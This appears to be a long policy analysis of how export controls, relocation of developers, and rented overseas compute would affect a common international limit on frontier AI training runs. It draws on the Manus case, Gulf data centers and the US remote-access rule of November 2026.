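A ban on sales doesn't affect chips that are already running. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that there were about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China: 460,000 that Chinese firms had bought legally, the 452,000 that were smuggled, and 904,000 that were Chinese-made. Chinese firms rent about a million more abroad, which brings the total to 2.8 million, though the follow-up article gives it as 2.7 million. The 90% range is 1.8 to 4.8 million.

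The follow-up used another method to reach 2.8 million. ChinaTalk estimated that China's AI services keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are in use about 55% of the time, which implies 431,000 of them. Training takes another 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. ChinaTalk then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, and divided 558,000 by 20% to get 2.8 million. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30% would give 1.9 million.

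The close agreement between the two estimates is therefore weak confirmation. The last step also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting between requests or training runs. Dividing only the chips at work, about 270,000 on average over the year, by 20% gives about 1.4 million.

A Chinese official's speech, cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's first article, provides another rough check. The official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If that is a 16-bit figure, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million in China.

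The stock has grown since. Adding Huawei's 2026 output to ChinaTalk's count gives about 2.7 million, excluding any H200s, newly smuggled chips and chips from other Chinese designers. The Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million, which includes chips rented abroad, is higher but not implausible.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | Reference runs at once |
|---|---|---|
| In China at the end of 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 1.8 million | 12 |
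| Smuggled into China through 2025, median (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 4.6 |
| Same, 90% range | 290,000–1.6 million | 2–11 |
| H200s held in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 4 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 6 |
| Huawei's output in 2028 with Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | Nearly 7 |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. Most of these chips are also used for other work, such as answering chatbot users and recommending videos. ChinaTalk's figure of 128,000 chips for training is slightly less than one reference run would need. But a government can reassign chips to training much faster than it can build a memory industry.

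### What refusing to sell can achieve

Denying chips to a country works best while everyone else keeps buying more. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so a country that can't keep up soon has a much smaller share. The computing power used in frontier training runs has grown even faster, at about five times a year. If that continued for two years, a frontier run would go from needing 145,000 H100s to needing 3.6 million, several times what Huawei could make in 2028 with Chinese memory. This is roughly how the American controls are meant to work, and on these estimates they hold China back.

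A common limit would remove that advantage. If the other governments stopped at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's run, a Chinese developer that wanted to go further would face a fixed target, and China already has about twelve times the chips needed to reach it. Better training methods would reduce the number of chips needed every year, while CXMT would produce more memory. The suppliers could still make the attempt slower and more expensive. They could also wait for old chips to fail, but that would take years.

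Most other governments are far more vulnerable if suppliers refuse to sell them chips. A state without domestic chipmakers like SMIC or CXMT would have to smuggle chips in or take over foreign-owned ones in data centers on its territory. The Supermicro case suggests that smuggling on the necessary scale might be possible, though it would be much harder for a small buyer once investigators were looking for smugglers. States that already host large numbers of chips would need monitoring even if no new ones arrived.

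China therefore stays on the list of governments that must agree, whatever the suppliers do. If it refused, it could also weaken the suppliers' control over other countries by selling Ascend chips to states they had cut off. China has few to spare while memory is scarce, but that could change by 2030 if its production grows anywhere near as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic case.

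## Developers that move to another country

Most states couldn't build a frontier developer of their own if the suppliers refused them chips, but one of them might gain an existing developer. If the United States and China both adopted a limit, a laboratory in either country could try to move to a state that hadn't. Changing its legal address wouldn't be enough, because a developer's staff, chips, power supply, investors and customers can move separately or not at all, and the old government keeps some power over the company as long as any of them remain.

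### What moves and what stays behind

| Part of the developer | Time to move it | What the old government can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Weeks | Nearly everything, if staff and machines are still in the country |
| Founders and staff | Months | Detain them on visits, prosecute them, or apply rules that follow citizens abroad |
| Weights and code | Hours | Punish whoever copied them, but not get the copies back |
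| Chips | Months to years | Forbid their export before they leave; supplier states can also refuse replacements |
| Power supply | Can't move; a new large connection often takes years | Nothing at the new site |
| Capital | Days for cash | Stop its own residents from investing, or order them to sell |
| Customers | They stay where they are | Block the service, or fine the company for offering it |

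The legal seat is the easiest part of a developer to move, but moving it does the least to escape a country's jurisdiction. An American developer that registered in Dubai but kept its engineers in San Francisco would still be within reach of American courts. Opening a subsidiary abroad achieves even less under rules that assign a company to its ultimate parent's country.

Weights are almost as easy to move, and far more valuable. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Staff who left with a copy would not have to repeat the training run, and would need chips only to improve the model and serve customers.

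A country can still have power over a developer that leaves if it controls access to customers the developer wants. ByteDance does much of its work in China, yet the United States forced it to give up control of TikTok's American business by threatening to shut the app out of the market. The legal publisher Chambers reports that ByteDance holds less than 20% of the new American joint venture, which was set up in January 2026. Such pressure would do little against a developer fully funded by its new host country.

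### Manus

Manus is the closest case so far of an AI company leaving one of the two leading countries. Its product is an agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks for its user. Engineers in Beijing developed the first version. According to Chambers, Manus set up a Singapore company around 2023, released the agent publicly in March 2025, raised $75 million that spring in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, and had its headquarters and core team in Singapore by the middle of the year. On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta, for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

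China's commerce ministry said ten days later that it would examine the deal. In March the authorities restricted two co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The Wall Street Journal, however, described this as guidance and not a formal ban. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. By then the deal had closed and Meta had built the technology into some of its products.

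Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The published decision gives no reasons, but Chambers reconstructs how China could claim jurisdiction. Chinese law lets officials review foreign investment made "indirectly", and the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, so the early work in Beijing could count as what was being sold. The law allows no appeal. Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, concludes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that moving the headquarters and cutting the domestic workforce may not end Chinese jurisdiction over technology that Chinese staff developed at home.

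Meta complied, and Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported on August 12 that Tencent and other original shareholders had bought Manus back. Manus resumed independent operations in September and announced in October that it had raised more than $500 million. It was still based in Singapore, according to an AFP report in Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*, and its two co-founders had appeared at a product launch there the month before. It was also hiring a team to make products for the Chinese market, which it had earlier abandoned.

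So Beijing reversed the sale but not the move. It had unusually strong leverage, since the founders were in China when officials wanted to speak to them, and Meta earned about a tenth of its 2024 revenue from Chinese advertisers. Manus is also much easier to move than a frontier developer. It had 105 employees and relied on other companies' models, so it didn't have to relocate a hundred thousand chips. Beijing only wanted to keep the technology away from an American company. If it had wanted to stop Manus from training a model in Singapore, it would have needed Singapore's help or some leverage over the people doing the work.

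### Moving before an agreement and moving after it

China has since made it harder to leave. Regulations in force since July 1, 2026 let officials review outbound investments for security risks, and the law firm Pillsbury lists fines and forced divestiture among the penalties. *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities*, from the law firm CMS, explains that sending technical staff to work abroad or training people across a border can now count as transferring technology. In May, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported, citing unnamed sources, that some leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval for foreign trips. Since September 15, the authorities have also been able to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers security. Officials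 don't always have to tell the person, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026).

This applies mainly to established companies, because a founder who leaves China before developing anything has no Chinese technology to export. Lim and Loo (2026) found in *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* that Chinese founders still wanted to set up in Singapore. The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups* describes their choice as staying in China for its scale or moving abroad from the first day.

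The United States has fewer ways to stop people from leaving, but Congress has acted against companies that moved only on paper. In the 1990s and early 2000s, several American firms reincorporated in places such as Bermuda to reduce their taxes. Under a 2004 law, a company that did this would generally still be taxed as American if its old shareholders owned at least 80% of the new parent and it had no substantial business in the new country. The law applied to moves completed after March 4, 2003, more than a year before it passed, but companies that had left earlier kept their tax advantage.

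A law on frontier training could use the same device. If it treated any developer that left after negotiations began as still American, developers would gain less by leaving during the talks. The government couldn't seize a data center abroad, but the law could make the company's American staff, investors and suppliers liable for helping it. A developer that had moved earlier would be a lawful resident of its new country, and the count would have to include that country's government. That outcome is better for negotiators, since they at least know whose consent they need.

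### The Bitcoin mining ban

Bitcoin mining is the best-measured case of computing leaving a country after a ban. Miners compete for new coins by using specialized chips to solve a mathematical puzzle. China hosted about half of the network's computing power before its crackdown in mid-2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates miners' locations from data provided by groups of miners, put China's share at zero that July and August.

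Over the same months, the American share rose from about 17% in April to 35% in August. Most of that rise came from the fall in the global total. If 46% of a network disappears and nobody moves, a country with 17% of the old total has 31% of what is left. Capacity then grew. Cambridge Judge Business School reported an American share of 37.84% in January 2022, and the whole network reached a new high that spring, so a ban in the country with half the world's capacity reduced the global total for less than a year.

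China's share of Bitcoin mining was back at 21.11% by then. The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China* reports that the researchers thought it physically unlikely that miners had left and returned so abruptly. Many had probably stayed and used foreign servers to hide their location. Bitcoin News, using data from the mining company Luxor, put China's share at 14% four years after the ban, the third largest in the world.

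Cambridge later estimated that the network used about 95 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, an average of nearly 11 gigawatts. The hidden industry's share, a fifth of that, was over 2 gigawatts, or about ten times the load of the reference run. This suggests that large users of power can hide from a determined government.

However, miners have advantages that AI developers lack. Mining machines exchange little data, so an operator can divide them among dozens of sheds and switch them off when the grid is short of power. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, and developers usually keep them together on one or a few large sites. No government controlled the sale of mining machines the way the United States controls AI chips. Miners could also go to any country with cheap electricity, as long as the supply lasted. Kazakhstan took many of the machines from China, then cut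 miners off its grid in January 2022 during a power shortage. The mining case is much better evidence of what happens when host countries have made no agreement than of how easily a frontier laboratory could hide.

### Threats to leave, taxes and pollution rules

Companies threaten to leave more often than they leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI had threatened to leave a market, not to move its laboratory, which was in California. In 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

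Economists have measured how firms respond to taxes. Johannes Voget (2011) compared 140 multinationals that had moved their headquarters to another country with about 1,900 that hadn't. He estimated that raising the tax on profits brought home by 10 percentage points would increase the share of companies that relocate by 2.2 percentage points, or more than a third. Lars Feld and Jost Heckemeyer (2011) reviewed 45 studies of foreign investment and found that it typically falls by about 2.5% when a country's tax rate rises by one percentage point.

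Environmental rules have effects of a similar size. Rema Hanna (2010) found that stricter American air-pollution law led the multinationals it regulated to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%, but most of their business stayed where it was.

American AI laboratories employ many researchers from abroad, and a developer that moved might keep them more easily than its American staff. Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva (2016) studied how top tax rates affect where the most productive inventors live. When these inventors keep 10% more of their income after tax, the number of native ones in a country rises by only about 0.3%, while the number of foreign ones rises by about 10%.

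None of these estimates measures how a developer would react to a ban on its main activity. A tax takes part of the profit, whereas a limit on training might stop the company from doing what its founders started it to do, and some of them would presumably pay a great deal to avoid that. But a developer that moves to escape a limit might lose its suppliers and customers, which a firm escaping tax can keep.

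### Whether the Gulf could host a frontier developer

A developer that refused an American limit would need the reference run's 145,000 H100s, or newer chips of the same capacity, and about 220 megawatts to run them. Most rich countries could supply the electricity. France, for example, exported a net 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, and a 220-megawatt data center running all year uses about 1.9. Chips are harder to get, but South Korea is one candidate because Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply it with more than 260,000 Blackwell chips over several years, equivalent to about 650,000 H100s.

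The United Arab Emirates is the most discussed haven because it offers land, money and electricity together. Its state-backed AI company, G42, is building a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI within a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. If the chips used as much power as H100s, one gigawatt would support more than four reference runs at once. *UAE a 'great American ally', says US official* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported in May that the first chips had arrived and that the first 200 megawatts would start "very soon".

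In November 2025 the United States approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 systems, or their equivalent, for each of two buyers, one in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia, according to ServerNews. Counting each as one chip worth 2.5 H100s gives about 87,500 H100-equivalents per buyer. Either buyer could then complete the reference run in about 166 days. (A GB300 module contains two processors. If the license counts modules, the capacity doubles and the time halves.)

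The approval came with conditions, and the known ones are mostly about keeping the technology secure. Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025) says that G42 must run the chips under a compliance framework approved under Commerce Department guidelines, and the UAE's ambassador has described joint oversight with the United States. These accounts include no limit on the size of a model that an approved customer may train.

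Washington loosened its control in July 2026. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) reports that G42 and its subsidiary Core42 may now buy advanced American chips without a license until April 6, 2027, unless Commerce decides otherwise. Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, received license-free status for their own projects in the UAE. After that date, the two firms must either have become American companies, a term the rule doesn't define, or ask Commerce for an opinion on their status. ServerNews, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the concession followed Emirati help in an American military campaign. Chip licenses evidently serve several purposes, and a president who needed the UAE's help in a war might not want to punish it over a training run.

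The war has also made the region less attractive as a refuge. Attacks in March hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it couldn't restore some of the data held there.

### How much less a determined developer would need

The argument for expecting few havens is that almost every candidate country depends on the same suppliers. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, France and South Korea all need Nvidia's chips, and American companies would operate many of the largest sites. If a developer defied an American limit from Abu Dhabi, the US government could end G42's license-free purchases and order Oracle and Microsoft to stop work. China could offer refuge without the suppliers' consent, but only if it stayed outside the agreement, in which case it would already be counted as a holdout.

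But once the chips are in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government could take over the building and keep them running. Nvidia could refuse to supply spare parts and support, so more machines would fail each month, but a training run of 100 to 166 days might well finish before too many failed. The government would lose access to many future chips, but it might still go ahead if it believed the model would be worth more than those chips.

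A developer could also manage with fewer chips. Training in 8-bit arithmetic for nine months reduces the reference run to about 27,000 H100s, or some 11,000 GB300s, which is less than a third of one buyer's original license. Taking the weights of an existing model would save most of the initial training. The team can be small at first. Former OpenAI staff launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 with about 30 people, and it already counts as within about a year of the frontier. But it was in the United States, with billions of dollars from investors and unrestricted access to American chips, so exiles could at best match its speed.

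The number of havens therefore depends on the limit. For a training run the size of Grok 4's, only a few states could provide the chips soon, and supplier states could probably stop most of those states if they acted before the chips were delivered. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,900 H100s, and almost any rich country could host one with machines it already has.

### How one host could restart the competition

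A government that hosts data centers will keep to a limit as long as it expects to lose more by breaking it than it would gain from a new developer. Suppose the UAE admitted a developer fleeing the limit. It would gain investment, skilled residents and early access to a model that nobody else is allowed to build. If the supplier states did nothing, Saudi Arabia and Qatar would expect less punishment for doing the same. They would also have less reason to hold back, because the model they agreed to prevent would exist anyway. Developers in countries that still observed the limit would start asking their governments for exemptions.

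The Gulf states are already competing. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told EnterpriseAM that each was building its own AI infrastructure and that they needed to treat these investments as a shared regional project.

Countries have competed in this way on corporate taxes. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano (2008) studied 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999 and found that when the others cut their tax rates by one percentage point on average, a country tended to cut its own by about 0.7 points. They attributed nearly all of the fall in rates to the removal of capital controls, the rules that had kept money from crossing borders. While those controls were in place, a country had less to gain by undercutting its neighbors.

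Chip licenses could restrain hosts in a similar way if the United States cut off the first defector quickly and made no exceptions for friendly governments. The November 2025 approvals suggest that this would be hard. Washington gave Emirati and Saudi buyers equal allowances at the same time, so if it excused one government, it would have trouble refusing the other.

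## Computing power rented in another country

A developer can keep its offices and staff at home and rent computing power in a country that hasn't adopted the limit, a practice known as remote access. The list of developers by country would stay the same, but the training run would take place on another government's territory.

### Four governments and one training run

A single training run can involve four states, as ByteDance's plans in Malaysia show. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the Chinese company intended to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips there. The American-designed chips would belong to Aolani Cloud, which is based in Singapore.

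The customer rents a block of servers, and its engineers upload their code and training data, then start and monitor the run remotely. The operator supplies power, cooling and repairs, and normally doesn't look at what its customers compute. A very large dataset can be quicker to carry than to upload. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described four engineers who had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. When a run ends, the customer downloads the weights, and closing the data center after that doesn't affect the model.

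| Part of the chain | Government | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer (ByteDance) | China | Forbid the company to train the model anywhere | It may not want to |
| Site | Malaysia | Cut the power, seize the machines, or order the operator to disconnect a customer | It may not know who the customer is |
| Owner of the chips (Aolani Cloud) | Singapore | Order the company to end the contract | The machines are in another country |
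| Designer of the chips (Nvidia) | United States | Refuse a license before delivery; threaten to withhold later chips | It can't seize machines in Malaysia |

Taiwan and South Korea could also refuse to make the processors or the memory. But once the servers are running, only Malaysia can stop them by force. China can order ByteDance to stop no matter where the servers are, so rented compute wouldn't turn Chinese developers into holdouts if China had joined the limit and enforced it. Host countries matter more when the customer's own government refuses to act.

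### Why a control on shipments misses the use

American export law traditionally applies when something moves. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes an operator that lawfully installs a chip abroad, where it stays in the building while a customer in a restricted country logs in and uses it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, used to regard this as outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that a company selling computing capacity doesn't ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user.

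In October 2023 BIS restricted sales of advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, even those in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies then couldn't lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent them, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the top ten importers of AI chips.

Those trade figures overstate how much computing power Singapore hosts. Nvidia attributed 22% of its chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 statistics in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most chips that companies buy through Singapore go straight to other countries.

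An agreement among supplier states could have the same gap. If the suppliers checked only the buyer and the destination, a host could import chips for a lawful purpose and rent them to a holdout a year later.

### How much Chinese developers rent

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centers across Southeast Asia. Moonshot has reportedly used chips in Thailand and asked about capacity in Europe. Such reports rely heavily on unnamed sources, since developers seldom publish where they train. According to Business Standard, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue wrote on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow into China. Even if he is right, the companies could have used smuggled chips instead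 of rented ones.

The planned Malaysian site would be large enough for a frontier run. A B200 equals about 2.3 H100s by the US government's measure of chip performance, so the site's 36,000 B200s would equal about 82,000 H100s. They would complete the reference run in about 177 days at 40% utilization.

The most cited estimate of the total comes from the Institute for Progress, whose October 2026 study reached the press mainly through Nikkei Asia and the Associated Press. The institute projected that remote access would provide up to a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and about a third by the end of 2027. The first figure roughly fits the institute's totals, in which the million H100-equivalents rented abroad are 22% of China's compute. The same million is 36% in ChinaTalk's April count, because ChinaTalk found far fewer chips in China.

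A million H100-equivalents would be enough for nearly seven reference runs at once, though these chips are spread over many sites and are also used for other work. According to the Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, the leading Chinese laboratories still depended on Nvidia hardware for their flagship models, especially in the intensive early stage of training, and many went abroad to get it.

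### American law before November 2026

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to send advanced chips to most of the world. It divided countries into tiers and exempted small orders of up to 26.9 million units of processing performance per customer per year, or roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to National Law Review. Its controls on model weights would also have limited some rentals. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and nothing replaced it for the next year and a half.

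That announcement led companies to ask whether the 2023 license requirement for buyers with Chinese parent companies had lapsed along with the diffusion rule, which had moved it to a different section of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). On May 31, 2026, BIS answered that it hadn't. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) both describe the answer as guidance on a requirement that had been in force since November 2023, though some companies may have experienced it as a new restriction. The guidance confirmed that a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore needed a license to buy the chips, but whether the subsidiary could rent them from someone else was still in dispute.

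The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate access to controlled technology through the cloud. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had still not passed it in November, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. If the Senate doesn't vote on it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

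### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a computing company in Singapore, has been suspected of helping Chinese customers get Nvidia chips they weren't allowed to buy. It denies diverting any chips illegally. Singapore filings that Reuters reviewed show that an Alibaba subsidiary financed a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed. The Singapore police and customs service began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. American officials carried out an on-site check that June.

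If Megaspeed sent chips to China, that was smuggling, which was illegal under existing law. If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers rented them, the business was probably lawful under most companies' reading of the rules at the time. An inspector can rule out smuggling by counting the chips in a building, but ruling out Chinese renters requires customer records, and the name on a contract may belong to an intermediary.

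Chinese companies expected tighter rules and hurried to reserve computing capacity abroad. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes a long-expected measure.

### The rule of November 16, 2026

BIS released the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on November 16, and it took effect three days later. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that he had never seen such a thing, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the government was divided over issuing the rule.

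The central provision applies to data centers everywhere outside the United States. A company needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance to certain companies (National Law Review, 2026). Those companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

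BIS can regulate chips that never move because it now counts a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which export law already covered. A Malaysian operator that lawfully owns 5,000 H100s therefore makes a transfer when it starts renting them all to ByteDance, even if somebody else imported the chips.

Two details make the threshold harder to evade. It covers the restricted companies' combined access at a site, so an operator with ten Chinese customers using 100 H100s each would exceed it. It also applies across "linked data centers", which share work over a network, to stop operators from splitting one large cluster into many small ones. A developer might still rent small blocks from operators that don't know about one another. But a training run across the blocks would be slow, and would arguably turn them into linked data centers.

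On paper, a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by using a middleman either. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule extends to customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a Chinese company. Chip sellers must obtain the data center's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center won't or can't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

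A separate provision requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Commerce can add other countries. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies don't need this license if the supplier files monthly reports, so Microsoft could equip a data center in Malaysia without it. Microsoft still couldn't rent 36,000 B200s there to ByteDance without permission, because the worldwide provision has no exception for American operators.

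The worldwide provision has two notable gaps. First, it exempts computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", which rank products, videos or posts and don't generate anything new, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. ByteDance and Alibaba have many legitimate uses for such systems, but somebody would have to notice if they switched the same chips to training a language model. Second, the rule doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in the United States, because those chips haven't been exported, though American courts and officials could reach the data center by other means.

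Operators that already provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face future export restrictions. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule never defines what volume is significant, though 12 million units is a reasonable guess. The reference run is slightly longer than 90 days, so a customer that already had enough chips could almost finish one before the deadline.

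### What the threshold allows

A chip's total processing performance is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is about 15,800. Twelve million units is therefore about 758 H100s or 334 B200s. The planned Malaysian site would exceed the threshold more than a hundredfold.

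At 40% utilization, 750 H100s perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second:

5 × 10^26 / (3 × 10^17) = 1.67 × 10^9 seconds, or about 53 years

Nobody could train a model like Grok 4 within the licensing threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 390 days, longer than the nine-month limit on worthwhile runs, but 8-bit arithmetic would halve that to about 190 days. A Chinese developer willing to be several years behind in scale could therefore still train a 10^25 FLOP model abroad without the operator needing a license.

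### Whether the rule will stand

BIS says that much of this business was illegal all along. The 2023 rule required a license for chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, and BIS now reads those words to include chips in a data center where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past projects contestable, and CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) treats renting to Chinese companies as having been legal until now. The new reading also looks strained given BIS's own earlier advice on cloud computing.

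The new provision may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale observes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute to regulate remote access, and then issued the rule without one. A court challenge would still be difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 shields Commerce's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. A challenger would probably have to show that BIS had acted entirely outside its statutory powers. If the Senate passed the bill, most of this uncertainty would disappear.

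BIS will also decide applications case by case, so the rule's strictness depends on who is in office. President Trump was beginning a visit to China when the rule came out, and one analyst quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* said it could give Washington a "fresh bargaining chip".

### Early effects

Lenders reacted before any regulator had taken action against an operator. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relays a Bloomberg report of November 25 that four loans totaling $7.8 billion, for data centers serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, were facing delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. No one had reported a cancellation. Bankers were also reconsidering whether to finance Aolani's chips for ByteDance. Aolani said it was working to stay within the rules.

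Nvidia had acted even earlier. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that at the start of November the company told operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese customers. That would keep the Chinese share below the 50% level that BIS says has mattered since 2023, but it would allow a far larger share than the new threshold does.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule of the company's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. A person familiar with Moonshot's work told Reuters that losing all overseas computing power could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Z.ai's next flagship model, due in November, was already late by November 26.

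That last delay is weak evidence about the rule, which was then a week old and gave existing operators until February to comply. The delay may also come from American developers' effort to stop rivals from distilling their models. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Feng quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects that effort to hurt some Chinese laboratories sooner than the rule would, because it affects the later stages of training. A shortage of rented chips would show up in the large early runs for the next generation of models.

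Chinese companies are looking for other ways to get computing power. They are exploring data centers in the United States and Europe through local entities with no obvious Chinese ties, though people in the industry told The Wall Street Journal that this is risky and that clusters big enough to train new models are hard to find. Dealers in smuggled chips have been stockpiling them. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that all three are moving part of their 2027 spending to Chinese suppliers. Tencent is considering moving as much as half of a budget that was to include at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) for Nvidia chips. Chinese chipmakers can't yet supply everything these companies want.

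### The case for leaving access open

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in 2023 that rented chips are in some ways easier to govern than sold ones, and proposed that American cloud providers identify their customers much as banks do. A government that controls digital access can limit how much computing power a customer gets and suspend it at any time, but it can't do this with a chip that has been shipped to Beijing. An operator also knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, which is enough to estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's code. If ByteDance trained a model on Huawei Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia instead, no foreign government would have that information or be able to cut off the computing power.

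Leaving access open also brings in money. Nvidia sells more chips, and Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. Huang used to argue that American sales in China served American interests. Renting might serve them better, because the hardware stays in countries friendlier to Washington. Tencent's new budget suggests that ending access sends the money to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

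But until November nobody was collecting most of this information. The Megaspeed investigation went on for over a year and a half without a public answer about who had used which chips. A government gains little from leverage it never uses, and meanwhile Chinese developers were training near-frontier models on hardware that the United States had tried to keep from them. I think visibility is a much stronger reason to license rentals with conditions than to leave them alone. BIS could, for example, approve a rental if the operator recorded every large run and stopped any that exceeded a stated number of FLOP. Nothing in the published accounts of the rule suggests that BIS plans to do this, but a common limit would need a similar condition.

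### Whether host states have to agree

If the United States can control who uses American-designed chips in Malaysia, Malaysia's consent to a limit may hardly matter. The first weeks of the rule offer some support for this. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said within two days that data centers there must comply, although he was unclear about how the rule would affect the financing of individual firms. The loans stalled without any action by a host government. Countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions and blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The United States has this reach because the foreign direct product rule covers nearly every advanced chip, wherever it was made.

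Singapore's response fits this view less well. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports the government's statement that it does "not condone" companies that use their association with the country to get around other countries' laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks and promised firm action against offenders, but added that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls. He also said his government tracks advanced chips in Singapore and knows "exactly how they are deployed". American inspectors need that information but can't enter a Singaporean data center without permission. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use, which would put its government in a similar position.

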